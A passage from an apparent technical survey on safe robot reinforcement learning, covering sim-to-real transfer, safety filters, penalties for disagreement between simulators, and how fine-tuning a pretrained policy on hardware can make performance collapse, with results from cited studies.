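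Ni and Kamgarpour remove that assumption. Their algorithm trains in a simulator, where it may break the safety limit. It finds a good policy for each of a representative set of tasks, and one cautious policy that is safe on all of them. On the real task, it combines the cautious policy with the others and moves towards the best one as evidence accumulates. They prove that, with high probability, every combination the robot uses meets the safety limit. The number of real samples it needs depends on how varied the tasks are, not on how many states and actions the robot has.

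The proof requires a single policy that is safe on every possible task, with some margin. Such a policy might be hard to find for the delivery robot, which carries both low and tall loads.

As in SOOPER, the limit applies to the average harm. Suppose the cautious policy stays 1 unit within the limit and a promising policy exceeds it by 4. A combination that uses the promising policy 20% of the time meets the limit exactly, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Ni and Kamgarpour define a combination to mean that the robot draws one policy at the start of a run and keeps it to the end. The robot could therefore follow the promising policy, which exceeds the limit, in one run out of five and still count as safe. Their experiments used a simulated grid world, so the guarantee has not yet been tested on a robot.

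A robot could also become less cautious as it learns what kind of task it faces. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) takes this approach by training safe behavior that depends on what the robot knows about the task so far.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) makes the robot's caution adjustable. The robot infers z from experience, as in PEARL, but its critic predicts a range of possible safety costs for each action instead of only the average. While z is uncertain, the robot judges actions by the worst part of that range. If an action has ten equally likely costs, eight of them 0 and the others 10 and 30, the average is 4, but the average of the worst 20% is 20. The robot may therefore initially reject an action that it would accept once z is more certain.

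The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards, in 64 environments that differed from the training environments. The safety cost was limited to 10.

| Method | Average reward | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred z with adjustable caution | 49.6 | 8.9 |
| SPiDR, the method of As, Qu and colleagues | 43.4 | 11.2 |
| Training against disturbed observations | 12.9 | 24.1 |
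| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 |

All four methods had met the cost limit during training. When Han and Feng removed only the adjustable caution, the cost started above the limit and fell only as the robot gathered experience. This is direct evidence, though only from simulation, that fast adaptation can leave the dangerous early phase in place and that extra caution at the start can remove it. But the method with adjustable caution earned less reward than domain randomisation.

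Their theoretical guarantee is weaker at the very beginning. It assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the training environments, and it bounds the expected cost by the limit plus an amount proportional to the error in z. Enough caution can cancel this extra amount, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable level of caution exists until the robot has collected some minimum number of real samples. Before then, the robot relies on a level that the designers calibrated in simulation.

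## Policies trained in simulation and run unchanged on a robot

A robot that adapts after a few trials still has to act before it has adapted. The most direct way to remove those trials is to do no learning on the robot. In zero-shot sim-to-real transfer, an engineer trains the policy in a simulator, freezes its parameters and copies it to the robot.

There is a strong case for training policies entirely in simulation, because the random actions and early falls all happen to simulated robots. Nobody has to stand nearby, lift a robot or replace a gear during training. Because the policy doesn't learn on hardware, it can't cause any hardware failures during learning, and no other form of transfer can guarantee this. A second robot of the same model can use the same policy.

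When a policy is trained in simulation and then frozen, the failures that matter are those that happen while the robot is using it, because the policy does not improve. A robot that learns on hardware may fall 15 times and then rarely again, while a robot that falls in one trial out of ten under a frozen policy will keep falling at that rate.

### From simulator to robot

Engineers first build a model of the robot from its design, including its masses, joints and motors. They then adjust the model to match the real machine, a step called system identification. They send the same commands to both, compare the movements and change the simulator's settings until the difference is small. Suppose a motor applies a torque of 2 newton-metres to a joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m². Without friction, the simulated joint accelerates at 4 radians per second squared. If the real joint accelerates at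 only 3, friction must be absorbing 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 newton-metres, so the engineers add that amount to the simulator. *ReLoco* (2026) identified the dynamics of the Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5-kilogram humanoid, before running a simulator-trained policy on it.

Measurements are never exact, and friction changes as a robot warms up and wears. Domain randomisation therefore gives each simulated robot slightly different properties, such as a friction anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Training looks for the policy π that maximises:

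average of J(π, ξ) over many random draws of ξ

Here ξ is the list of physical settings and J is the expected return with those settings. A policy that works only when friction is exactly 0.5 scores badly on most of the simulated robots, so training favors movements that work across the whole range.

This much practice is feasible because a graphics card can simulate thousands of robots at once. The robots share one policy, and each update uses experience from all of them. A robot that falls starts again immediately. On a single graphics card, As and colleagues ran 200 million steps of training in under an hour. A real robot receiving 50 commands a second would need 46 days of continuous motion to complete as many steps.

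Randomisation protects only against the differences between simulation and robot that the designer includes. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning framework for autonomous training of industrial robotic manipulators* lists many that a simulator may leave out, including slack in gears, delays between command and movement, the pull of cables, and drift in the camera's calibration. Any of these can change a robot's stopping distance or contact force, so a command that is harmless in simulation may be dangerous on the robot.

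### Walking on real robots

Walking is the clearest success. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training the company's Figure 02 humanoid with thousands of simulated robots, which walked on varied terrain and had to cope with trips, slips and shoves. According to the company, this gave years of experience in a few hours, and ten real robots then walked with the same network and no further tuning. The real robots also corrected their motor torques thousands of times a second to compensate for errors in the simulated motors. Figure did not report how many trials it ran or how often the robots fell, so its account is evidence that the method works but not of how often it fails.

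*World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) reports 37 successes in 40 trials with a Unitree G1 on stepping stones, stairs, gaps and beams. *SSR* (2026) reports that a humanoid walked 1.3 kilometres outdoors in 40 minutes without a misstep. If falls happen at random at a steady rate, that result is still compatible with an average of one fall about every 13 minutes. Even at that rate, the robot would fall several hundred times less often than Bohlinger and Peters's simulated humanoids, which fell about once every two seconds while learning from scratch.

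A policy can work on a physical robot but be less precise than it was in simulation. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) ran one policy on seven kinds of humanoid and reports a 100% success rate, but every robot followed speed commands less accurately than in simulation. The gap was larger for two full-size robots, probably because their gears have higher ratios and their joints have more slack.

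Failures are more common on surfaces that the simulator represents poorly. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid had to cross a soft gym mat six centimetres thick. The researchers tested several policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation, and the robot fell with all of them, but it crossed with every policy trained under disturbances to the joint torques. This may be because such disturbances can stand in for effects that the simulator's settings leave out.

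A simulated success rate can also fail to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) compared two policies for crossing a deep gap, one of which had been penalised for stepping near edges. In simulation, one succeeded in 100% of attempts and the other in 99.94%. On the real robot, they succeeded in eight and three attempts out of ten, respectively. A simulated measure of where the feet landed did show a clear difference, with scores of 0.84 and 0.21.

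*AGILE* (2026), which describes a training process for humanoids, names inaccurate models of motors and contact as main causes of failure during development, along with policies that demanded movements the real motors could not follow. Engineers usually discover such problems by running a bad policy on the robot. An engineer who watches the robot fall, corrects the simulator and tries again is also learning by trial and error on hardware. Papers that report only the finished policy omit these falls.

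### Contact, soft objects and cameras

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) quotes a robotics executive on why walking is easy to simulate: "the floor doesn't do anything." Hammering a nail is harder to simulate because the simulator has to reproduce the forces and friction between the hammer and the hand. If these are slightly wrong, the policy can learn a grip that works only in simulation.

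Soft objects and fluids are even harder to simulate. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, say that existing simulators cannot accurately reproduce sponges, marker traces or poured water. They add that building and tuning an accurate simulator can take months, and that engineers often have to repeat the work for each new task. That work may not be worthwhile for a task that a robot could learn on hardware in an hour. The survey *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* concludes that better simulators will not completely close the gap between simulation and reality.

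*From Prediction to Action* (2026) trained models entirely in simulation to shape flexible strands, then ran them on a real arm with strands of three stiffnesses. After each action, the arm lets go, moves back and photographs the strand before choosing the next action, so one wrong prediction need not ruin the whole attempt.

Another approach is to learn only the parts that simulate well. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a policy trained in simulation makes the high-level decisions about contact, and a conventional controller handles the physical interaction. Engineers had to adjust only a few masses and stiffnesses for the real robot. For most objects, the robot succeeded in every pushing trial. It also repositioned objects against their surroundings in 22 of 25 trials, and errors in visual tracking probably caused the three failures. In *TDC* (2026), the policy chooses the direction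 in which the arm should yield, and a human operator sets the stiffness and force.

Cameras add their own errors. If a camera gives the wrong position for an object, the robot can fail even when its policy responds correctly to that position. Designers can train policies to handle some of these errors. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) first taught a robot to walk under ideal conditions, then added harder terrain and put noise and drift in its perception. This helps if the real errors resemble the simulated ones.

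### A table six millimetres too high

A small error can make a frozen policy fail repeatedly. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, trained a policy to pick up objects in simulation, using rigid bodies and domain randomisation. On the real robot, the policy controlled either a rigid gripper or a compliant one, which gives way when it presses on something. The table below shows the results when the work surface was six millimetres higher than expected.

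| Gripper | Attempts that achieved a lift | Attempts with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Compliant | 63.3% | 16.7% |

A policy that was never trained with this error will probably lower the gripper to the usual height and press it into the table. The force is roughly the stiffness multiplied by the distance the gripper is pushed past contact. If a rigid gripper and arm have a combined stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, an extra six millimetres produces 120 newtons. With a compliant gripper that lowers the stiffness to 2 newtons per millimetre, the force would be only 12 newtons. These stiffnesses are invented, but they illustrate how a change of hardware can reduce the harm from a mistake without correcting it.

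The policy had no practice with the compliant gripper either, so the improvement did not come from learning. The danger depended on how hard the robot pressed when it was wrong, so a high success rate under the expected conditions would have been a poor measure of it. A safety stop also means that a precaution worked, and it is much better than a crushed gripper.

At the rate in the table, 100 attempts with the rigid gripper would cause about 53 safety stops, and the next 100 would cause as many. A robot that kept learning might correct the error quickly. For example, the arm in Schoettler and colleagues' experiments learned to handle position errors of up to three millimetres in fewer than 20 attempts. The engineer could also vary the height of the table in simulation and retrain the policy, but only after someone had noticed that the height mattered.

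### Penalising disagreement between simulators

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, penalises a policy in training wherever simulators with different physical settings disagree. It does this by replacing the ordinary safety cost c with:

c + λ × v

where v is the variance of the predicted next states, added up over all the quantities that describe the state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two simulators both predict that a slow step will tilt the robot by 10 degrees. The variance is 0, so there is no penalty. For a fast step, they predict 6 and 14 degrees. The average is still 10, but the variance is 16, so the fast step costs an extra 16λ. Without the penalty, training could treat the two steps as equally safe.

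The theorem guarantees that a policy which meets the cost limit in this penalised training also meets it on the real robot, provided the penalty is at least as large as the extra cost that the simulator's errors could add. A proof by As and colleagues shows that disagreement can provide such a penalty if the errors are bounded and λ is suitable. But the size of those errors is unknown before the first deployment, so the designer has to choose λ by judgement and simulated tests. Like SOOPER's guarantee, this one covers only expected cost.

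As and colleagues tested policies on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, running ten trials per policy. With SPiDR, the robot completed every trial without falling. With RAMU's default settings, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, although RAMU, an earlier method, was also designed to tolerate modelling errors. A method designed to be robust can therefore still be unsafe on a particular robot.

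A cautious policy can perform worse because it may avoid a fast movement that is safe but for which the simulators predict different outcomes. The loss was small on the Go1, and on the race car the cautious policy did better than the one trained with plain domain randomisation, which drove too fast and often overshot its target. In Han and Feng's simulated test, however, plain domain randomisation earned the most reward. The loss in performance therefore depends on whether speed helps or hinders the task.

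### Building a safety filter into training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, start from a danger that the designer can describe exactly. A control barrier function, h, is positive when the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. For a robot near an obstacle, h can be the free distance between them. A safety filter then requires:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α limits how fast the robot may use up its remaining margin. If α is 0.5 per second, a robot one metre from the obstacle may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. At 20 centimetres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. If the policy proposes 0.8 metres per second at one metre, the filter reduces it to 0.5.

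Many robots constantly run a filter that corrects dangerous actions. Yang and colleagues use the filter only during training in simulation, and they subtract reward whenever it corrects the policy, so the policy should learn to propose safe actions itself. They remove the filter on the real robot because the robot's measurements are noisy and its computing power is limited.

They compared the parts of the method in 1,000 simulated environments, where a point had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall.

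| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. It had not learned to avoid proposing dangerous actions, because the filter always corrected them. Adding the penalty largely solved this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The filter is therefore worth keeping on if the robot can run it, even when the policy has learned to avoid dangerous actions.

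Yang and colleagues prove that the filter keeps h close to its intended limits when the simulation's time steps are short. The proof covers a simplified model with the filter running, so it does not guarantee that the real robot is safe without the filter.

Yang and colleagues then ran the policies on a Unitree G1. The robot steered around obstacles even when its speed command would have driven it into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without seeing them, while a policy trained without the filter and penalty caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations usefully show the robot handling two dangers that the designers had described in advance, but Yang and colleagues do not report the number of trials. The G1 also relied on its camera to locate obstacles, so it could still hit one that the camera missed.

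### Generated worlds

Designers normally build simulated scenes by hand, which limits how many different situations a policy can train on. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI to build 100 scenes for a robot arm. A language model turned an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder" into a layout, and a second program generated the objects and background. The language model then rejected physically implausible scenes.

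The policy started from a model trained to imitate recordings of real robots. It then practised in the generated scenes for five days on eight graphics processors. To measure how much variety helped, Choi and colleagues trained policies on different numbers of scenes and tested each policy in 50 new ones.

| Training scenes | Success in training scenes | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
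| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

Policies trained on more varied scenes did worse in familiar scenes but much better in new ones. They did worse partly because all the policies had the same total amount of practice, which left less for each scene when there were more of them. A policy trained on three hand-built scenes succeeded in 96.7% of attempts in those scenes but only 36% in the generated scenes.

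Choi and colleagues ran 120 trials on a real arm with the original policy and 120 with one trained on all 100 generated scenes. The success rate rose from 21.7% to 75%, and the share of trials with physical mistakes, such as a bad grasp or a dropped object, fell from 66.7% to 18.3%. This is good evidence that training in generated scenes can prevent many failures on hardware. But the study did not count collisions or measure excessive forces. It also covered only picking and placing, mainly because the generator could not yet reliably make many other kinds of object.

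More varied simulation can help humanoids too. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk to objects and move them by imitating simulated demonstrations. On the real robot, a policy trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 43.3% of trials, compared with 46.7% for one trained on the same number of real demonstrations. When the researchers changed the starting positions and objects, a policy trained on a larger, more varied simulated set succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 23% for the policy trained on real demonstrations.

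A generated scene still relies on a conventional physics engine, so generating more scenes does not correct a wrong model of friction. A learned world model can correct it, because it is trained on recordings of real interactions. *DayDreamer* and *Beyond Domain Randomization* both used such models. But a model trained only on successful walking has little basis for predicting a fall, and recording falls requires a robot to fall. *WorldMirror* (2026) builds interactive simulated worlds from existing recordings of robots, which could at least avoid collecting new data for each scene.

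### When a frozen policy is enough

A frozen policy is enough when the engineer can simulate the main dangers, real trials confirm a low failure rate, and the remaining failures do little harm. Walking on firm ground and moving rigid objects with an arm that limits its force often meet these conditions. In these cases, learning on the robot would add risk for little benefit.

Whether to keep the policy frozen or continue learning on the robot also depends on how often the robot will perform the task. Suppose a frozen policy fails in 1% of attempts, and further learning would cause 40 extra failures but then reduce the rate to 0.2%. Each later attempt would avoid 0.008 failures on average, so it would take 40 / 0.008 = 5,000 attempts to offset the extra failures. A warehouse robot might reach that in two weeks, while a laboratory robot might never reach it. The calculation assumes that all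 failures are equally harmful, but a single fall that wrecks a humanoid could do more damage than hundreds of dropped boxes.

If failures share a cause that the engineer can identify, it is usually safer to correct the simulator and train a new policy there than to train on the robot. Learning on the robot becomes necessary when nobody can simulate the cause well enough, as with a wet sponge, or when the robot keeps changing as its parts wear. Simulation can still make that learning safer. In *SLAC*, Hu and colleagues used a crude simulator to teach a two-armed mobile robot a set of safe movements, and the robot then learned in less than an hour on hardware which of them to use for each task. Fine-tuning a finished policy carries a different risk, because its performance can collapse at the start.

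## What happens when a simulator-trained policy keeps learning on the robot

In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As and colleagues used three robots to study how to keep a simulator-trained policy from collapsing when it resumes learning. A Franka arm had to use camera images to find a cube and lift it, a Unitree Go1 had to follow commands for speed and direction, and a race car had to park at a goal as quickly as possible. All three policies had already mastered their tasks in simulation.

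Every policy did worse as soon as it moved to hardware, which is the ordinary sim-to-real gap. The arm reached the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its goal. A frozen policy would have stayed at that lower level. But when the robots kept learning with common default settings, training became unstable and none of the three robots improved. Transfer had removed the random trials at the start, but the robots now faced a different risky period, in which a fairly good policy could get worse.

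### How learning makes a good policy worse

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm used in these experiments, trains a policy and a critic together. Each update moves the policy towards the actions for which the critic predicts the most future reward. After training in simulation, the critic predicts the future reward an action would lead to in the simulator.

Suppose the simulated tyres grip better than the real ones, so the critic assigns a high value to late braking. On the real car, late braking causes a skid. The critic was trained on few skids, so its value estimates for actions during a skid are very unreliable, and some are too high. The policy moves towards those overestimated actions. If three actions are all worth 5 but the critic's errors are +2, 0 and −2, the policy favours the action estimated at 7 because of the error. The next run contains more skids and more unfamiliar situations,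 where the estimates are even worse.

As and colleagues call this cycle a "downward spiral". They reproduced it with a simulated race car by slightly changing the car's physics after pretraining. While the car's performance fell, the critic's estimates became too high across much of the new data.

New data also correct the critic, so the spiral isn't inevitable. The outcome depends on whether the critic's errors are corrected before the policy acts on them.

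### Giving the critic time to catch up

The usual remedy is to update the critic several times for each update of the policy. Let M be the number of critic updates per policy update. As and colleagues compare the policy update that the robot actually makes with the one it would make if the critic had fully adapted to the data collected so far. In simplified form, their bound on the difference is:

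error in the policy update ≤ β × C × q^M × E

E is the critic's error before the M updates, and q is the fraction of that error left after one update. β is the policy's learning rate, and C measures how strongly the policy update depends on the critic. Moving from simulator to robot makes E large. A policy distorted by this error then collects different data, which can make E large again in the next run.

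The table shows how much of the critic's error remains for two possible values of q.

| Critic updates per policy update (M) | Error left if q = 0.9 | Error left if q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

TD3, another widely used algorithm, has M = 2 by default. As and colleagues recommend M = 20 and a learning rate of 0.00001 for the policy. In their simulated tests, the unstable setting was M = 1 with a rate of 0.0003. If q is 0.9, moving from that setting to the recommended one makes the bound about 220 times smaller. It also reduces the number of policy updates from 1,250 to 62 in a run with 1,250 critic updates.

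The bound gives a reason to expect these changes to help, but it can't be used to choose a safe M. Nobody knows q for a new robot, and with q = 0.99 even 20 updates leave most of the error. The derivation also assumes that the critic is already close to its best fit and that each update brings it closer. Even a critic that fits all the data so far can be wrong about situations the robot has never met.

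### The recipe and its tests

As and colleagues combine the slower policy updates with several other steps:

1. Pretrain the policy on thousands of simulated robots with varied physics.
2. Keep the old data at first. Half of each training batch comes from the old data and half from the robot, and the robot's share then rises to 100%.
3. If the old data are unavailable, use a warm start instead. The robot runs the pretrained policy without changing it until it has collected some real data. The arm and the Go1 collected 5,000 steps each, and the car collected 1,250, which took about 21 seconds of driving.
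4. Carry over the internal state of the training software. This includes the optimiser's record of recent updates and the slowly changing copy of the critic that stabilises its training.

They tested most of these choices separately, repeating each experiment on hardware with three random seeds.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Update the policy as often as the critic and at the same learning rate | No improvement on any of the three robots, even with a warm start |
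| Leave out the warm start | A clear drop in reward on the Go1 and the car, but the arm learned anyway |
| Add data from up to three earlier real training sessions | Better performance on all three robots as the data accumulated |
| Keep the simulator's data and leave out the warm start | Faster and more stable learning |
| Start with 90% real data instead of 10%, on the arm and the car | Faster but less stable learning, with good final results either way |
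| Pretrain the Go1 policy on 128 simulated robots instead of 8,192 | Similar reward in simulation, but lower reward and less stability on the real robot |

They also tried M = 1, 5, 10 and 20 in simulation with changed physics, such as a more slippery floor for a Go1 and a G1 humanoid. Learning was much more stable with a higher M and a lower policy learning rate. They did not test the fourth step separately, so its contribution is unknown.

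With the full recipe, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes, including resets. After 20 trials, the car parked faster and more precisely. The evidence is strongest for the slower policy updates, because all three robots needed them.

The Go1 result needs some care because the researchers deliberately weakened the pretrained policy. They limited forward speed commands in simulation to 0.5 metres per second instead of the usual 1.5, so that the robot would have something left to learn. A policy trained on the full range transferred well without any learning on hardware, so the safest option for that robot was better training in simulation.

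As and colleagues measured reward and did not count falls, collisions or emergency stops. A drop in reward is more dangerous on some robots than on others. An arm that closes its gripper beside the cube loses reward but probably damages nothing, while a four-legged robot that loses stability may fall. People reset the robots and supervised them for safety throughout. The study shows how to prevent a collapse in performance. It is reasonable to expect fewer accidents as a result, but we don't know how many fewer.

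### The same drop after training on recordings

A robot can also pretrain on recorded data, such as human demonstrations or old training runs, and then continue learning by trial and error. Researchers call this offline-to-online reinforcement learning. It avoids the sim-to-real gap if the recordings come from the same robot and task, but performance can still collapse when the robot starts to act.

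Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, distinguish two kinds of collapse. In "unlearning", performance drops at the start but may recover. In "forgetting", the drop destroys so much of the earlier training that recovery becomes nearly impossible. On a simulated kitchen task, two standard methods fell to almost 0% success once they stopped using the old data, and never recovered. Both kinds of collapse would put a physical robot at risk, but forgetting would cause many more bad trials.

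Zhou and colleagues also use the phrase "downward spiral", but for the opposite error, underestimation. Methods that learn from recordings deliberately give low estimates to actions missing from the data, because nobody can check what those actions would do. When the robot begins to act and reaches unfamiliar situations, the low estimates there reduce the estimates for the good actions that led to them, and the policy abandons those actions. Making the critic more pessimistic might therefore help a simulator-trained robot but make this problem worse.

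An earlier method, *Cal-QL* (2023), was designed to prevent the drop by tying the critic's estimates to the value of a reference policy, so that they would not start unrealistically low. In Zhou and colleagues' kitchen test without old data, its performance still dropped at first, then recovered to barely above its starting level. Their method, WSRL, runs the unchanged policy for 5,000 steps and then switches to an ordinary learning algorithm without the pessimism. Its performance also drops at first but recovers quickly.

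On a real Franka arm, WSRL raised success at inserting a block from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm start. A method that learned from scratch with the same recordings failed all 20 attempts after 50 minutes. Pretraining gave a large advantage, but during the warm start the arm was still using a policy that failed about a third of the time. If each of those failures could break something, a longer warm start would risk more damage.

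Results from before and after fine-tuning show whether the robot improved overall, but it might have done much worse in between. For example, *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports the number of successes in 30 attempts at each of three real manipulation tasks. With its method, 10,000 steps of learning on the robot raised the number from 20 to 25, from 13 to 15 and from 8 to 13. With a comparison method, the number rose from 8 to 15 on one task, stayed at 0 on another and fell from 5 to 3 on the last.

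### Keeping a good policy from being overruled

Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, keep the pretrained policy available throughout training. At every step, the old policy and a new policy that is still learning each propose an action. A frozen critic scores the old policy's action, a second critic that keeps learning scores the new one, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. This preserves good behavior as long as the learning critic is roughly right. If it wrongly gives the new action the higher score, the robot will still try it. To make that less likely, the learning critic starts as a copy of the frozen one.

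In a test of the method, a Franka arm started with a policy trained to imitate 50 to 100 human demonstrations. After at most two and a half hours of learning, it had improved on all three tasks.

| Task | Original policy | New method | IBRL, which starts with a random critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| Assembling a pipe | 20% | 75% | 0% |
| Collecting parts, with the bins changed | 35% | 70% | 0% |

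IBRL also chooses between an old and a new policy, but it relies on a critic that starts untrained. On the two harder tasks, it ended up performing worse than the old policy.

This study also recorded safety violations. While learning to insert the peg with IBRL, the arm twice pressed so hard against the board that it shut down. The new method caused none, and its early movements looked smoother. Two events are too few to establish a difference in risk, but they show that fine-tuning can produce dangerous forces even when the robot has a decent policy to fall back on.

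Pretraining can also produce an unsafe policy. Dodeja and colleagues trained a Cal-QL policy on the same demonstrations and tested it without further learning. The version that sampled its actions from its learned distribution moved jerkily and caused four safety violations in 20 trials. It succeeded in 20% of the trials, compared with 70% for the policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations.

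### Whether to keep the old data

Zhou and colleagues argue that a robot can discard its old data after a short warm start, and that learning from those data for longer slows later progress. As and colleagues found that keeping the simulator's data made learning faster and more stable, but they phased those data out over five runs, so their robots also ended up learning only from new experience. In both studies, the robot needs familiar data at the start and does better without them later.

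Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more general explanation for the conflicting results. They compare the average return in the recordings with the return of the policy trained on them, and recommend preserving the recordings or the policy, whichever has the higher return. A robot that has learned a good policy from clumsy recordings should stay close to that policy, while one that has learned a poor policy from expert recordings should keep learning from the recordings.

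They tested this rule in 63 simulated settings. Where the policy was better, methods that stayed close to it won in 24 of 32 cases. Where the data were better, methods that kept using them won in 19 of 23. Where the two were about equal, the rule predicted the result in only two of eight. Overall it was right in 45 settings and predicted the opposite of the result in three. The rule is useful guidance, but it doesn't transfer directly to simulator data, because the data in these tests came from the same environment in which learning continued.

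In the study, learning well also conflicted with starting safely. In 13 of the 23 settings with better data, the robot did best when it kept the recordings but reset its policy and critic to random values. On hardware, that would bring back the random early phase. Continuing to penalise unfamiliar actions kept the early drop small, but in 27 of the 32 settings with a better policy, a warm start without that penalty gave better results. An engineer who chooses a method by its final score could therefore choose one with a very bad start.

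### Using the simulator's critic without changing it

Since the trouble starts with a wrong critic, a designer might discard it and keep only the policy. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, tested this on six simulated manipulation tasks. A critic pretrained on expert recordings was little better than a random one, and on several tasks it was worse. They explain that the pretrained critic had learned the value of following the old policy, while fine-tuning needs the values for a better policy. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which used a different algorithm, reports that adding a pretrained critic reduced forgetting in some simulated environments but not in others.

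A critic from a simulator may be more useful, because a simulated robot can make thousands of mistakes and learn how bad each one is. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, freeze the simulator's estimate of how promising each state is, written V, and use it to add to the reward:

new reward = r + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

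Suppose V is 4 when a peg is far from its hole and 5 when it is close. If r is 0 and γ is treated as 1, moving closer gives a reward of 1 and moving away gives a reward of −1. Even if the true values on the robot were 2 and 3, the robot would still learn to move the peg closer. The method needs the simulator to rank states correctly, which is much easier than predicting exact rewards. It also looks only a few steps ahead on the real robot and relies on V for everything later.

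Yin and colleagues tried this on a real Franka arm with tasks whose physics the simulator modeled poorly. The arm learned to hammer a nail and push several objects with 100% success within an hour, and reached 70% success at inserting a table leg within two hours. With ordinary fine-tuning methods, the arm learned more slowly and its performance sometimes dropped sharply.

Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues freeze even more in *Simulation Distillation* (2026). Their robot plans by predicting the results of many possible action sequences and choosing the best. On hardware, it updates only the model that predicts its movements. The parts that interpret its sensors and judge the predicted outcomes stay as they were in simulation. The robot then learns from real data by correcting its predictions, such as whether a foot will slip.

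The researchers tested a UR5e arm on two assembly tasks and a Unitree Go2 on soft foam and a Teflon-covered slope. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the method improved steadily and typically scored about twice as high as the alternatives, several of which collapsed during fine-tuning. When the researchers also let the critic, which estimates value, change, forgetting returned. When they let the part that interprets the sensors change, the robot could no longer do the task at all. These results are strong evidence that changes to the critic can cause the collapse.

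The method depends on varied practice in simulation. When Levy and colleagues pretrained only on expert movements, simulated success at inserting a peg fell from 90% to 10%. Freezing the value estimates also limits how good the robot can become, because it can't learn to tell a good result from a slightly better one if the simulator didn't distinguish them. An owner who mainly wants to avoid a dangerous drop in performance may find that limit acceptable.

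### How long the drop lasts

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its starting performance across 24 simulated runs. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps and all 24 within 38,000. At ten commands a second, the rate Zhou and colleagues used for their arm, the median would be 20 minutes of motion and the longest recovery a little over an hour. Some four-legged robots learn to walk from scratch in about that time.

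The paper suggests keeping the pretrained policy as a fallback or delaying large updates. A fallback can end a long decline in performance, but the robot has to switch to it before an accident. Average reward over several runs would reveal the decline too late to prevent the first fall. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore combine small policy updates with a recovery policy that can take over while the robot is still moving.

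## Experiments that count failures when knowledge of danger is transferred

A recovery policy only brings the robot back to a safe position, so it may be equally useful whether the robot is learning to trot or to jump. Other methods transfer different knowledge about danger, such as which actions tend to end in a fall. Experiments on these methods often counted failures as well as reward, so they test more directly than most whether transfer makes learning safer.

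The basic mechanisms come from studies dating from 2017 to 2023. Most of the evidence in those studies is from simulation, but newer methods still use their ideas.

### A second policy that keeps the robot upright

In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained two policies in a simulator. They rewarded the task policy for moving forward and the protective policy mainly for keeping the robot from falling. They expected the protective policy to work better in a new environment, because standing upright depends less on the exact physics than running does.

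To check this, they moved three simulated robots to a different physics simulator and added a delay of 8 to 50 milliseconds. The table shows how long each policy kept the robot safe, as a share of the longest possible run.

| Simulated robot | Task policy | Protective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 15% | 75% |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 30% | 100% |
| Walker2D (two-legged walker) | 17% | 97% |

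This is good evidence that the ability to stay safe can survive a change that ruins the ability to do the task. But a robot that only stands still learns nothing, so it also needs a rule for switching between the policies. A learned estimator scores how safe the robot would be if it took one step with the task policy and then followed the protective policy. The protective policy takes over when the score drops below a lower threshold, and the task policy resumes when the score rises above an upper one. With a single threshold, the robot often switched back and forth and ended up in positions unfamiliar to both policies.

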